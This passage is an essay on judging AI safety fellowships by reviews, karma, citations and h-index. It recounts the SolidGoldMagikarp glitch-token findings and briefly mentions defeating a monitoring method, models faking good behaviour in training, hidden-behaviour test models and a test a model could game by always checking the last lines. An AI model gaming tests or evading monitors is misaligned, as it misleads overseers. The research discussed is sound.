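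LASR's record of five acceptances out of five in 2024 is hard to assess without knowing how selective the workshops were. If they accepted 80% of such papers, all five would get in about a third of the time. Authors can also often submit a paper to more than one workshop. A paper with a 60% chance at each of two workshops has an 84% chance of getting into at least one, and five such papers would all succeed 42% of the time. The record probably shows that LASR's teams can reliably finish a presentable paper in thirteen weeks. That matters to applicants, but it falls well short of showing that the papers are among the best in the field.

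### Would other reviewers have agreed?

In 2014, the organizers of NeurIPS measured how much its decisions depended on who happened to review a paper. The conference received 1,678 submissions that year and accepted 414. The organizers split the reviewers into two committees of equal size, which independently decided on the same 170 papers, about a tenth of the total (Lawrence, 2015, *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment*).

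Four papers dropped out before review. *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* (2024) gives the results for the other 166. Both committees accepted 22 papers and both rejected 101. They disagreed about the remaining 43, or 26%. That figure understates how much they disagreed about acceptances, because most of their agreement was on rejections, which are common. The first committee accepted 43 papers in total and the second rejected 21 of those, so roughly half the accepted papers would have been different with other reviewers.

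The committees still agreed much more often than they would have by chance. Had each accepted the same number of papers at random, they would have agreed on about 11 acceptances instead of 22 and disagreed about 39% of the papers instead of 26%. Reviewers evidently share some idea of what a good paper is, even if they apply it unevenly.

NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, when it had more than five times as many submissions. The program chairs again sent 10% of papers to two independent committees, as described in *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) gives the full results. The committees disagreed about 23% of the papers, and the chairs estimated that about half of the accepted papers would change if the process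 were run again. The growth in submissions had therefore not made decisions noticeably less consistent. The chairs also concluded that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary. If this applies to orals, the most selective tier, an oral is weaker evidence of exceptional quality than its rarity suggests.

Submissions to NeurIPS have more than doubled again, from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, so the 2021 result may no longer hold. The chairs of the 2025 conference believe that growth has made reviewing noisier, because they have to recruit less experienced reviewers and area chairs. They also noticed reviewers raising their scores just to end a discussion with the authors, then privately criticizing the paper or staying silent. But the chairs did not use a second committee to measure consistency, and they thought decisions overall met the standard of earlier years.

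In the 2014 figures, a paper that the first committee accepted had a 51% chance of being accepted by the second, and one that it rejected had an 18% chance. If a small cohort had six papers, three of them accepted by one committee, and sent all six to a second committee that behaved the same way, about two would be accepted on average. A program that cuts a research area because its acceptances fell from three to two may therefore be reacting only to a change of reviewers.

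### Does main-track acceptance measure quality?

There is still a good case for paying attention to main-track papers, because the reviewers have no stake in the fellowship's reputation and apply the same standard to fellows as to everyone else. A program can raise its count of forum posts by asking fellows to write more, but it has little influence over which papers NeurIPS accepts. If reviewers can tell good safety research from bad, teams submit their best work, and rejection is a sign of a weaker paper, then a program with a higher acceptance rate has probably produced better research.

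Reviewers are probably better at judging whether a safety paper is technically sound than whether it will help. If a team discovered a simple trick that defeats a monitoring method several AI companies rely on, the companies would want to know at once, but a reviewer might find the trick too obvious to be original. An elegant method that works only on tiny models could do better in review and make no difference to safety. NeurIPS's 2025 program chairs admit that their reviewers may not be qualified to judge some new topics, and that even experienced reviewers can struggle where a community of experts is still forming. Area chairs can partly correct for this. The program chairs say that many area chairs argued for papers the reviewers disliked, and often succeeded.

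Some safety research would be a poor fit for a main track even with ideal reviewers. An analysis of how a government should license AI models has no experiments to assess. A test of one company's latest model may be out of date by the time a decision arrives, about four months after submission. Replications are unoriginal by design, though they are valuable when companies rely on a safety result. Position-paper tracks, reproducibility tracks and TMLR publish some of this work, so a program that counts only main-track papers will undervalue fellows who do it, and will also miss any work its fellows never submitted.

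Teams don't always know which of their papers is best. In 2021, NeurIPS asked authors for their opinions of their own submissions. NeurIPS's *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions and Peer-review Decisions?* reports that co-authors disagreed with one another about quality, and that authors disagreed with reviewers. It advises readers to take the outcomes of submissions "with a grain of salt". Timing also affects which papers fellows submit. A fellow may submit the study that is ready in May and keep the stronger one for further experiments. LASR's teams each write one paper, so they have less choice than a MATS fellow who finishes with two studies and a post.

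For its 2027 conference, ICLR is limiting authors who have never published at a major conference in the field to one submission each. Many people who join a fellowship are in this group. Everyone else may submit up to 20 papers. Programs might respond by holding back weaker papers, which would raise their acceptance rate at ICLR but reduce their number of papers there. Comparing the 2027 rate with earlier ones would then be misleading.

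Rejection is weaker evidence about a paper than acceptance is. In the 2014 experiment, the second committee accepted 27% of all the papers. It accepted 18% of those the first committee had rejected and 51% of those the first committee had accepted. If Leila's study of planted bugs was typical, its rejection in September is only modest evidence against it and doesn't justify giving up. If a paper had an independent 25% chance at each of three conferences, it would have a 58% chance of getting into at least one. The true figure for a typical paper is lower because weak papers tend to be rejected repeatedly, but resubmitting clearly helps.

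Resubmitting a paper costs money, however, because someone has to revise it, perhaps run new experiments and reply to another set of reviewers. By then, a fellow from a three-month program may have a full-time job elsewhere. Programs with long extensions can pay fellows to keep working on their papers. Those papers may therefore end up at better conferences than papers from a program without extensions, even if the first drafts were equally good.

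Even noisy review is better than none, because a mentor who helped design an experiment can easily overlook its flaws, and an outside reader has less reason to be generous. At NeurIPS 2025, some papers with high scores were rejected because area chairs found serious problems that every reviewer had missed. ICLR searched its 2026 submissions for references to publications that do not exist, an error that became common as authors began writing with language models. Software flagged papers with suspicious references, at least three people checked each one, and ICLR rejected every paper with a confirmed case. Invented references are easy to catch, though, and passing this check is little evidence that a paper's experiments are sound.

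Review at ICLR 2026 had its own problems. ICLR ran two detectors over more than 75,000 reviews to find those written entirely by a language model. Then someone exploited a flaw in the submission system and leaked the names of authors and reviewers. ICLR reset all scores to what they were before the authors replied and assigned new area chairs, who had to infer how each discussion would have ended. It later found that papers had similar outcomes to those with the same scores in earlier years.

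A funder judging a particular paper can learn more from its reviews than from the decision. ICLR publishes reviews, including those of rejected papers, so the funder can see whether reviewers found a mistake in the experiments or just thought the topic too narrow.

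## Forum posts, reports and other work outside peer review

Much of what fellows produce never goes through peer review. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024, LessWrong posts were the most common type of publication, at 45%, though fewer than half of the alumni responded. Fellows post on forums partly because it is faster and partly because their readers are there. Until quite recently, most academics dismissed alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend) as "very fringe", according to David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal quoted in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. A researcher who wanted informed comments therefore had good reason to post on LessWrong or the AI Alignment Forum, a smaller companion site for specialists.

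Other work does not fit the form of a conference paper. An official who has to comment on a draft law next month needs a short report now, and a test set like Leila's 300 programs is most useful as a download. PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety, had 12 fellows in summer 2024. Its account of their projects links to 11 recorded talks, two LessWrong posts, one unfinished piece and one full paper. Several other projects were on their way to publication, but a count of papers at that point would have included only one for the whole cohort.

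### The SolidGoldMagikarp post

A language model reads text as tokens, which are chunks the size of a word or less. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) reported on two months of work at MATS in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*. They found that some of the 50,257 tokens shared by OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 make the models behave very strangely.

Rumbelow and Watkins found the tokens by accident while sorting token embeddings into clusters. An embedding is a long list of numbers that tends to place a token near others with related meanings. When they looked up the token nearest the middle of each cluster, the same odd strings kept turning up, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint", whatever the cluster was about. They first guessed, wrongly, that these tokens had unusually small embeddings. Many were close to the average embedding of all tokens.

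When they asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it produced "distribute". They asked a GPT-3 model to repeat every token on the list and discarded those it got right, which left a few thousand. ChatGPT could repeat most of these, leaving 374. About 241 were fragments such as "ysics", which ChatGPT turned into "physics". The other 133 or so had odder effects. For example, when asked to repeat "StreamerBot", the GPT-3 model could output "You're a jerk."

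Rumbelow and Watkins offered a partial explanation. The token list came from text scraped from the web, but the models were trained on a more carefully chosen collection. A string could be common enough in the scraped text to get its own token, yet appear so rarely in training that the model never learned how to use it.

Readers who commented on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* filled in some of its gaps. One traced several of the strings to a list of the most active members of a Reddit community where people count upwards, one number per comment. Another argued that the clustering result was peculiar to GPT-2 and would not hold for GPT-3. A third pointed to a 2019 paper with a similar method for generating prompts, the post's other subject. A fourth reproduced the substituted words but not the insults, and asked which model and prompts the authors had used. A good conference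 reviewer might have raised any of these points. But the authors did not have to answer them before publishing, and nobody was responsible for checking the parts that readers did not comment on.

A year later, Land and Bartolo (2024), two researchers at the AI company Cohere, made a more thorough check in *Fishing for Magikarp*. They built an automatic test for such tokens. For some models, it looks for embeddings that resemble those of tokens known to be unused, and for others, embeddings that have stayed close to zero. It then takes the most suspicious 2% and checks whether the model can repeat them. Land and Bartolo found faulty tokens in all 24 models they list, usually between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary, so the general finding has held up well. The most famous example, " SolidGoldMagikarp", failed the test in two models that borrow GPT-2's token list, but not in GPT-2 itself.

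### What 18 citations leave out

MATS lists the post under the names Cooper and Watkins (Rumbelow now uses the name Cooper) and gives it 18 citations. Its page for the summer 2022 cohort features the post beside *A Toy Model of Universality*, a paper on how small neural networks learn certain mathematical operations, which has 144. The paper may well have been more useful to other researchers, but the citation counts don't show that it was eight times as useful.

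One reason is that several works share the citations to the discovery. Rumbelow and Watkins put the technical details in a second post, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, and Land and Bartolo cite the two posts separately. Writers who need a reference can now cite only Land and Bartolo, whose paper appeared in the main proceedings of EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. The original post is likely to lose more citations to a later paper if that paper is better.

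The count of 18 citations also excludes any changes engineers made in response to the post. On 14 February 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins added a note that OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT, though the strange behaviour persisted in an older model. If OpenAI's staff read the post and fixed the fault, the post directly affected a product with a very large number of users.

### Karma

A post's karma is the sum of its readers' votes, with each vote weighted by the voter's standing on the site. The SolidGoldMagikarp post had 683 karma and 206 comments, according to LessWrong's *Glitch Tokens* (2023), a page of posts on the subject. The same post had 134 karma on the specialists' site, according to AI Alignment Forum's *Glitch Tokens* (2023). An evaluator who compared one program's LessWrong scores with another's Alignment Forum scores would be comparing votes from different groups of voters.

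Karma is available within days and free to collect. It is a good measure of what interested the forum's readers, and a post with a very low score has probably influenced few of them. But readers vote for posts that are funny or easy to follow as well as posts that are right. The second SolidGoldMagikarp post, which gave the technical details, got 113 karma, a sixth of the first one's score. One LessWrong commenter was puzzled that the first post had become the tenth highest-scoring of all time after adjustment for inflation. The adjustment is necessary because scores rise as a site gains voters, so a program's newer posts may score higher than its older ones without being any better.

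High karma doesn't guarantee that anyone will build on a result. One respondent to MATS's survey planned to choose projects that connected with other people's work, because they feared they would otherwise write something up, get "some LW upvotes" and see it forgotten.

### LessWrong's annual review

LessWrong tries to correct for passing enthusiasm with an annual review of posts at least a year old. Users nominate posts, write reviews of the nominees, and then vote on those with at least one review. In the round for 2023, users nominated 662 of the year's 6,264 posts, and 209 of the nominees ended with at least one review and a positive vote total (*Voting Results for the 2023 Review*). The top 50 go on permanent display.

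The SolidGoldMagikarp post ranked nineteenth (*Voting Results for the 2023 Review*), in the top third of one percent of everything posted that year. One reviewer noted that newer models had mostly lost the fault but thought there was still an interesting lesson in the post. "The ' petertodd' phenomenon", Watkins's later post about another of the strange tokens, had 192 karma, more than the technical sequel, but ranked only 161st, so the review ranking evidently doesn't just follow karma.

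Ranking in the LessWrong review is still a poor measure of research quality. The review ranks posts on all subjects together, and in 2023 a guide to interior decorating finished one place above a long report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* reports only 333 voters, and the 24 with the most karma cast 16% of the votes. More recently, LessWrong has also weighted each vote by the voter's standing, as *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* explains. The first review hid authors' names from voters, but later ones have mostly shown them, so a new fellow competes with well-known writers on reputation as well as content. Raemon (2024), in *The 2023 LessWrong Review*, discusses whether to hide the names again.

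The results also come late. LessWrong announced the 2023 ranking in February 2025, two years after the SolidGoldMagikarp post appeared, so a program could not have used it to decide whether to extend the authors' funding.

### Use by companies and governments

A fellow's work has an effect outside the research community if it leads a company to change its product, but outsiders seldom learn the reason for a change. Rumbelow and Watkins inferred the ChatGPT patch from how ChatGPT behaved, and they had noted that it was changing daily. OpenAI may have fixed the fault because of their post, or an unrelated update may have removed it. Land and Bartolo's case is clearer. They reported a fault in how Google's Gemma models handled certain HTML tags, and the Gemma team released a fix in response.

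Counting only public cases would also penalize fellows who keep dangerous findings private. Some readers of the SolidGoldMagikarp post asked whether such faults should be kept private for a while. A fellow who reports a dangerous flaw to a company and never publishes it may have done the most useful work in the cohort, but would have no output by most counts.

Governance work depends even more on evidence of use. AI Safety Camp's tenth edition produced a course on legal liability for AI. A course has no single finding that a later paper could cite or a reader could try to reproduce, and if its students are lawyers and officials, few of them will vote on LessWrong. If a student later drafts a rule on who pays when an AI system causes an accident, the course may have shaped that rule, but the draft probably won't mention it. An evaluator would have to interview the student and find out what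 else influenced the wording. Even then, the evaluator would know only that the course was influential. That wouldn't show that its advice was good, because governments sometimes adopt bad advice, particularly when it supports what they already wanted to do.

### Should evaluators count posts?

An organizer of AI Safety Camp asked evaluators to count LessWrong and Alignment Forum posts as well as papers, and linked to about 50 results from past camps. The organizer was replying to a critic who had looked only at the camp's papers and found two from 2022 or later, one in a second-tier journal and one at a NeurIPS workshop. Many participants are new to the field, and the camp does not push them towards selective conferences. The organizer also argued that most of the safety research people now consider groundbreaking did not first appear in a peer-reviewed journal.

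The critic replied that peer review is at least a basic check that work is new, clearly written and above some minimum standard. Posts have no such minimum, so a count treats a post reporting six months of experiments the same as one written in an afternoon. The camp's posts covered many different areas, and the critic, lacking the time and expertise to read them all, commented on only one. It seemed to the critic slightly weaker than one of their own posts, which had taken nine person-weeks and was not quite good enough to publish. The critic guessed that the camp's team had spent 24 person-weeks on its post, but a member of the team put it at 12 to 15.

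Evaluators who ignore forum posts will miss SolidGoldMagikarp and nearly everything from programs that don't aim at conferences. But a single total that combines posts and papers will mean very little. The sensible course is to report posts separately and have someone competent read a random sample.

### Asking experts for a score

PIBBSS took a step toward an expert panel by asking mentors to score its 2024 projects. Six of the eight who responded gave the outcome at least 7 out of 10, and one described a fellow's work as "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp", the study of the internal workings of neural networks. The percentile is more informative than a score out of 10 because it names a comparison group. But the mentors were all scoring projects they had supervised, and they had often helped choose the question. An expert panel would have several people with no stake in the program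 score the same works on a common scale, preferably without knowing who wrote them.

Experts' ratings of people, rather than of their work, can change a lot. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (LawrenceC, 2023) gives figures from an anonymous senior researcher who had met many junior people before 2021. The researcher guessed how promising each person had seemed when they met, then rated how promising they currently seemed, often after looking up what they had done since. For the 60 people who were already motivated by AI safety when they met the researcher, the mean change was 0.05 on a ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.37.

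The average rating therefore hardly changed, but many individual ratings changed substantially. If the changes followed a normal distribution, about 47% of the 60 people went up or down by more than one point, and about one in seven by more than two. These shifts are large because most scores were between 5 and 8. The two people the researcher now rated highest had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

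Some of the change must be real, because people improve, so the standard deviation doesn't measure only error. But the researcher recalled the early scores already knowing how the careers had gone. Hindsight would tend to pull the remembered scores towards the current ones, so scores recorded at the first meetings might have differed even more. A program that relies on a mentor's early impression to decide who gets an extension should expect to turn down some of its best future researchers. Averages over a whole cohort are steadier because individual errors partly cancel out. With 60 people, the standard error of the mean change is about 0.18, though averaging doesn't correct for a rater who is too generous to everyone.

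Scoring finished work should be easier than scoring a researcher's promise. Several judges can read the same paper or post, and the program can measure how far they disagree. They can also check a proof or rerun some code, whereas a first meeting gives them little to check. Judges may still disagree, as the NeurIPS experiments with two committees showed. A commenter on *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* pointed out that many safety researchers consider some of their colleagues' work useless or even harmful. A judge with that view might give a technically flawless study 2 out of 10 because the line of research seems pointless. The program can limit this problem by choosing judges with different views and asking them to score soundness and importance separately.

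A member of MATS's staff has suggested that a panel could assess fellows' research at the end of the program. The main obstacle is the time this would take. If three experts each spent three hours on each of 100 projects, the review would take 900 hours from people who already have little time to spare. Reviewing a random sample of 20 projects would take 180 hours. The sample would be too small to rank the fellows but large enough to give a rough idea of the average quality of the cohort's work, including work never submitted to a conference.

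## Citations and the h-index

A citation is an entry in one work's reference list that points to another work. Anyone can look up a paper's citations in seconds, while an expert panel may need hundreds of hours to judge a cohort's work. MATS reports at least 17,000 citations and "an organizational h-index of 59". Both figures depend on the database used, and both grow as a program gets older and larger.

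### Where the counts come from

MATS took an earlier citation total from a Google Scholar profile, so the latest one probably comes from there too. Google Scholar's software crawls the web for academic documents. According to Google Scholar's *Publisher Support*, it covers peer-reviewed papers, theses, preprints, abstracts and technical reports, and extracts their references automatically. It also groups the versions of a work and pools their citations. *Not everything published on the Internet counts in Google Scholar* explains that a web page with references doesn't necessarily add to the count, though a few library guides and student handbooks do. Most forum posts fall outside Google Scholar's scope, so a LessWrong post that builds on a fellow's paper will usually add nothing to MATS's total.

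Semantic Scholar is a free database run by the Allen Institute for AI. *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (Kinney, Anastasiades et al., 2023) explains how it works. The database draws on more than 50 sources, including arXiv, publishers and its own web crawler. Software converts each PDF to text, finds the reference list and splits it into entries. It then compares the title and authors in each entry with those of papers in the database, and records a citation when they are similar enough. A separate model merges duplicate records of the same paper. Kinney and colleagues warn that extracting text from PDFs is prone to errors.

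Merging different versions of a paper can be hard. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, one of the papers MATS features, appeared as a workshop poster by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, but the main conference version is by Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), with the authors in a different order. One author is listed as Logan Smith at both meetings and as Logan Riggs on MATS's page. If a database split one paper with 100 citations into two records with 50 each, the total would stay the same, but neither record would count towards an h-index of 59. If it failed to merge two versions of a paper that cites MATS's work, it would count the same reference twice.

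Google Scholar usually finds the most citations. *Google Scholar, Microsoft Academic, Scopus, Dimensions, Web of Science, and OpenCitations' COCI* (2020) traced about 3.1 million citations to 2,515 highly cited documents from 2006, and Google Scholar had 88% of them. The comparison did not include Semantic Scholar. Mazure (2025), in *Why are my citations lower in Elements than in Google Scholar?*, quotes an earlier comparison in which 48 to 65% of the citations that only Google Scholar found came from sources other than journals, such as theses, conference papers and unpublished work. This matters for AI safety because much of its literature is preprints and conference papers. Other services have narrower rules, such as Crossref, which counts a citation only if both works have one of its own identifiers.

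These differences affect totals more than rankings of papers. *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* (2022) reports that Google Scholar's counts correlate almost perfectly with those of two subscription databases, Scopus and Web of Science, in nearly all of 252 subjects. Two programs can therefore compare their citations fairly if both use the same database. But Google Scholar's figures are harder to check than Semantic Scholar's. *Google Scholar – Platforming the scholarly economy* criticizes Google Scholar's counting methods as opaque and protected as a trade secret, whereas Semantic Scholar publishes much of its code and lets anyone download its data.

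### How the h-index works

The physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the h-index in *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output* (Hirsch, 2005) as a single number to summarize a researcher's output. A researcher has index h if h of their papers have at least h citations each and the rest have no more than h each. Suppose a researcher has five papers with 40, 9, 4, 3 and 0 citations. Her h-index is 3, because four of her papers have at least three citations but only three have at least four. One more citation to the fourth paper would raise it to 4. A thousand more to the first paper would leave it at 3. Hirsch considered this limit on the effect of a single paper an advantage, because a few "big hits" with many co-authors can inflate a citation total.

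Hirsch also discussed applying the index to groups. The condensed matter physicists at his university had a joint h-index of 118, while the highest individual h-index among them was 66 and their individual h-indexes added up to over 300. A group's h-index can rise simply because the group gets bigger. If two programs each had the five papers above and merged, the merged program would have two papers with 40 citations, two with 9 and two with 4. Its h-index would be 4, up from 3 for each program, without any improvement in the research.

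Age has a larger effect. An h-index cannot fall, and it can keep rising for years after the last paper. Hirsch illustrates this with a simple model in which a researcher publishes p papers a year and each paper receives c citations in every later year. After n years, consider the newest paper that counts towards h, published in year y. It has c(n − y) citations, and py papers have appeared up to that point. Both numbers equal h, which gives

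h = cpn / (c + p).

At constant rates of publication and citation, a program's h-index grows in proportion to its age. A program that published 50 papers a year, each cited 20 times a year, would have an h-index of about 29 after two years and 57 after four. If it published 100 such papers a year instead, its h-index after four years would be 67, only 17% higher.

The model's result of 57 is close to MATS's h-index of 59. MATS says its 215 publications come from the last four years, or about 54 a year, so its h-index is what one might expect of a program of this size and age whose papers typically receive around 20 citations a year. That would be a good record, though the model ignores the growth in MATS's cohorts. Hirsch suggested that an h-index of about 18 might be typical for a physicist becoming a full professor, but it would be a mistake to compare MATS's figure with an individual's,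 because it reflects the work of many researchers.

### What 17,000 citations and an h-index of 59 imply

MATS's 215 works have 17,000 citations, a mean of about 79 each. Its h-index of 59 means that 59 of them have at least 59 citations each, which accounts for at least 59 × 59 = 3,481 citations, about a fifth of the total. Hirsch found that physicists' citation totals were usually three to five times the square of their h-index. MATS's total is 4.9 times the square of its h-index, near the top of that range, which suggests that a few of its works have very many citations.

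The three numbers also set a minimum for how unevenly MATS's citations are spread. The 156 works outside the top 59 have at most 59 citations each, or 9,204 in total. The top 59 must therefore have at least 7,796 citations, which is 46% of the total and an average of 132 each. At least 73% of the works are below the mean of 79. An applicant who reads "215 publications and 17,000 citations" and expects a typical MATS paper to have 79 citations will be too optimistic, because the median is at most 59 and may be much lower.

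A handful of papers could account for much of the gap. If five works had 1,500 citations each, they would make up 44% of the total, and the other 210 would average 45. Any such papers are probably among those MATS features first, which include three from 2023: the one on interpretable features, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* and *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. MATS could settle the question by publishing a table of citations per work next to its total.

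### Why the total rose by 38% in six months

Most of the 4,700 or so citations that MATS gained between May and November probably went to works already on its list. The 15 or so new works would have needed an average of 157 citations each within months of appearing to account for even half of the increase. The 200 older works could account for all of it with an average of 23.5 each.

Researchers keep citing older papers as long as they keep writing about the same subjects, so the rise mainly reflects research from earlier cohorts. A funder should not read it as a sign that MATS's output improved during those months.

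MATS's citation total may have grown more slowly after May. MATS's guide for applicants listed 7,800 citations in January, so the total grew by about 1,100 a month until May and by about 780 a month afterwards. But MATS also added around 40 works to its count between January and May, and the existing citations of any older papers among them would have increased the earlier figure.

To find out where the rise came from, an evaluator would need each work's citation count in May and in November, and the date it joined the list. The evaluator could then separate new citations to old works from citations to newly added ones. Semantic Scholar's data would help because it links each paper to the papers that cite it, whose dates show when the citations appeared. Large amounts of data are difficult to get out of Google Scholar, and *Google Scholar, Web of Science, and Scopus* (2018) describes web-scraping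 software as the only practical way. With 215 works, though, someone at MATS could look up every count by hand and save a copy with each announcement.

### Citations by cohort

In MATS's publication tracker, citations depend strongly on a cohort's age. The table gives the mean citations per fellow as of May 2026. Fellows appear only under their latest cohort, so the fair comparison is down each column. The months since each cohort began are approximate.

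| Cohort | Months since start | Main program only | Continued into the extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (winter 2023–24) | 28 | 41.7 | 45.9 |
| 6 (summer 2024) | 23 | 33.0 | 37.8 |
| 7 (winter 2024–25) | 16 | 10.3 | 18.9 |
| 8 (summer 2025) | 11 | 0.9 | 8.3 |
| 9 (winter 2026) | 4 | 2.2 | none listed |

Fellows who continued from cohort 5 had more than five times as many citations as those who continued from cohort 8, but the extra time they had to be cited could explain nearly all of the difference. Suppose that fellows in every cohort receive no citations for the first seven months, while they do the research and publish it, and about 2.2 a month after that. This rule was chosen to fit cohorts 5 and 8, but it also predicts about 35 citations for cohort 6 and 19 for cohort 7, close to the actual figures of 37.8 and 18.9. Two correct predictions are weak evidence, particularly as one popular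 paper can shift a cohort's mean. Still, the figures give no reason to think that the later fellows' work was less useful to other researchers.

The column for fellows who did not continue is more erratic. Cohort 9 has a higher mean than cohort 8 despite being seven months more recent, perhaps because its figure still includes everyone who would go on to the extension. Cohort 8's mean of 0.9 across 21 fellows represents only about 19 citations, so one well-cited paper would have changed the mean substantially.

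Multiplying each cohort's mean by its number of fellows gives about 6,850 citations for cohorts 5 to 9. MATS's total in May was about 12,300. The remaining 5,450, or 44%, presumably went to work by fellows from the first four programs. MATS was much smaller during those programs, the last of which took place in summer 2023. The real share may be higher, because the tracker reports citations per fellow and probably counts a paper by two fellows twice. It would be lower if the tracker missed some highly cited papers or its counts were out of date.

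### Comparing papers of the same field and year

Comparing each paper with others from the same field and year is fairer than using raw citation counts. *The Leiden Manifesto for research metrics* (Hicks, Wouters and colleagues, 2015) sets out ten principles for using such figures and recommends percentiles for this comparison. It notes that leading cell biology journals receive about ten times as many citations per article as leading mathematics journals. A raw count would therefore make an average biologist look better than an excellent mathematician.

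Suppose Leila's study of planted bugs has 12 citations two years after she posted it. An evaluator finds 400 preprints on the security of language models from the same month, and 340 of them have fewer than 12 citations. Her study is at the 85th percentile. If the evaluator compares it with 3,000 preprints from all of machine learning, and 2,100 have fewer citations, it is at the 70th percentile. Either field is acceptable, but a program should choose one before looking at the results. It should also compare papers of the same type, since review articles attract more citations than most original research.

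The program could then report what share of its works are among the 10% most cited in their field and year. By definition, the share for the whole field is about 10%, so 43 of 215 works would be twice the usual rate. One very highly cited paper barely changes this measure. A work with 2,000 citations would add about nine citations to the mean of a program with 215 works, but only half a percentage point to its share in the top 10%. Hicks, Wouters and colleagues make the same point about universities, which one highly cited publication can lift from the middle to the top of a ranking based on averages.

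### Do citations show that research made AI safer?

Even a perfect comparison by field and year would measure attention from other researchers, which may have nothing to do with safety. The activation engineering paper describes how to steer a language model by changing its internal activity while it runs. It presents the method partly as a way to draw out abilities that prompting and further training leave unused. In the paper, the method is used to make text less toxic, but a company could use it to make a chatbot better at selling things. If the company published its results and cited the paper, that citation would count as much as one from a team that had used the method to stop a model from lying.

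Researchers also cite work they disagree with. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, another paper on MATS's page, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas argue that a model trained on random walks through Manhattan has a coherent map of the city. Others had taken the model's mistakes as evidence that it had no such map, and their work presumably gained a citation when this paper disputed it.

Well-known co-authors also make citation counts harder to interpret. The fellow's co-authors on the sycophancy paper, which is about chatbots' tendency to tell users what they want to hear, include several prominent researchers at Anthropic, whose papers would be widely read with or without a fellow. An evaluator could compare the paper with others that the same senior researchers published that year without a fellow. If those had just as many citations, the count would be weak evidence that this paper was unusually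 good. The comparison would not show how much of the credit belongs to the fellow.

Fellows and mentors in a small field are also likely to cite one another. If each of MATS's 215 works cited five others on the list, that would produce 1,075 citations, or about 6% of the total. Many of these would be reasonable, but they would not show that anyone outside the program had used the research. Hirsch points out that self-citations affect the h-index much less than the total citation count, because only those to papers near the threshold can change the index.

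A defender of citation counts can reply that they still show use by others. Thousands of researchers with no stake in MATS thought its fellows' work worth mentioning, and some built on it. Even a critic must think a result important enough to dispute. This is a good argument for work meant to help other researchers. *AuditBench*, for example, provides 56 language models with hidden behaviours, on which researchers can test methods of finding such behaviours. If many teams cite it because they have tested their methods on those models, it is serving its purpose.

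The argument is much weaker for research with a different audience. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham test in simulation whether inspectors could detect the training of a large AI model from a data center's electricity use. The paper would be valuable mainly if governments used the method to enforce an agreement, which they could do without citing it. Hicks, Wouters and colleagues say that evaluators should measure research against its stated mission, and that a review may consider relevance to policy or industry instead of academic excellence. They also warn that the meaning of citation counts has long been disputed, so small differences deserve little weight. For example, a program with an h-index of 59 is not meaningfully ahead of one with 57.

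The *San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment* (DORA), which a group of journal editors and publishers began drafting in 2012, asks funders to consider datasets, software and influence on policy as well as papers. It also says that a paper's scientific content matters much more than publication metrics, especially when funders assess early-career researchers. But DORA mainly opposes judging papers by the journal they appeared in. It encourages researchers to use a range of measures for individual articles, so it gives MATS no reason to stop reporting citations.

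Relying on citations alone could also change what fellows study. Hicks, Wouters and colleagues describe how Australia funded universities in the 1990s using a formula based largely on the number of papers they published. Universities then published more papers, but in less-cited journals. A fellowship that chose mentors by citations would instead favour popular subjects, where more people can cite a paper, over neglected ones where an extra researcher might do more good.

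An evaluator would learn much more from reading some of the citing papers than from the citation total. Semantic Scholar automatically sorts citations into background information, use of a method and comparison of results. It also marks some as "highly influential", for instance when the citing authors say they "build upon" the earlier work, but never citations between papers that share an author. None of these categories separates safety research from work on making models more capable, or praise from criticism. A person could make those distinctions for a random sample of 100 citations in a few days. If 20 of them came from safety researchers who had used the work, the true share would probably be between 13% and 29%, or roughly 2,200 to 4,900 of MATS's 17,000 citations.

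## What fellows say they would have produced anyway

Reading the papers that cite a fellow's work can show whether other researchers used it, but not whether it would have existed without the fellowship. A fellow's counterfactual output is what she would have produced if the program had not existed or had not admitted her. The program's effect is the difference between her actual and counterfactual output. Programs that want to estimate this effect usually ask the fellows.

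### Four ways a program can change a fellow's output

A fellowship's clearest effect is a paper that would not otherwise exist. Suppose an engineer at a payments company takes three months off for a fellowship, tests whether language models hide their mistakes, and publishes the results. If nobody would have run the tests without the fellowship, the program has added one paper.

A program can also make a paper appear sooner. Suppose a doctoral student posts a study in June that he would otherwise have finished in December. If you count papers in July, the program appears to have produced an extra one. If you count a year later, there is no difference, because the paper would have existed by then either way. The six months may still matter. If an AI company chooses a monitoring method in September, the study can influence that choice only if it is already out.

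If the fellowship only makes a paper better, the number of papers stays the same at every date. Leila might have built her planted-bug test alone but put every bug in the last ten lines of a program, so that a model could score well by always looking there. If her mentor notices and she moves the bugs, she still writes one paper, but its conclusion now holds.

The fellow may instead write about a different subject. For example, a physicist who would have published a paper on image recognition publishes one on detecting deception in language models. The total number of papers does not change, but the number of safety papers rises by one. The gain is the value of the safety paper minus the value of the one he would have written. If he would have written a different safety paper anyway, the gain could be negative.

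### Displacement

A fellow may also do work that someone else would otherwise have done, which is called displacement. Leila can truthfully say that she would not have written her paper without the program, but her mentor would then have given the idea to a doctoral student. The program's effect therefore depends on what that student did instead.

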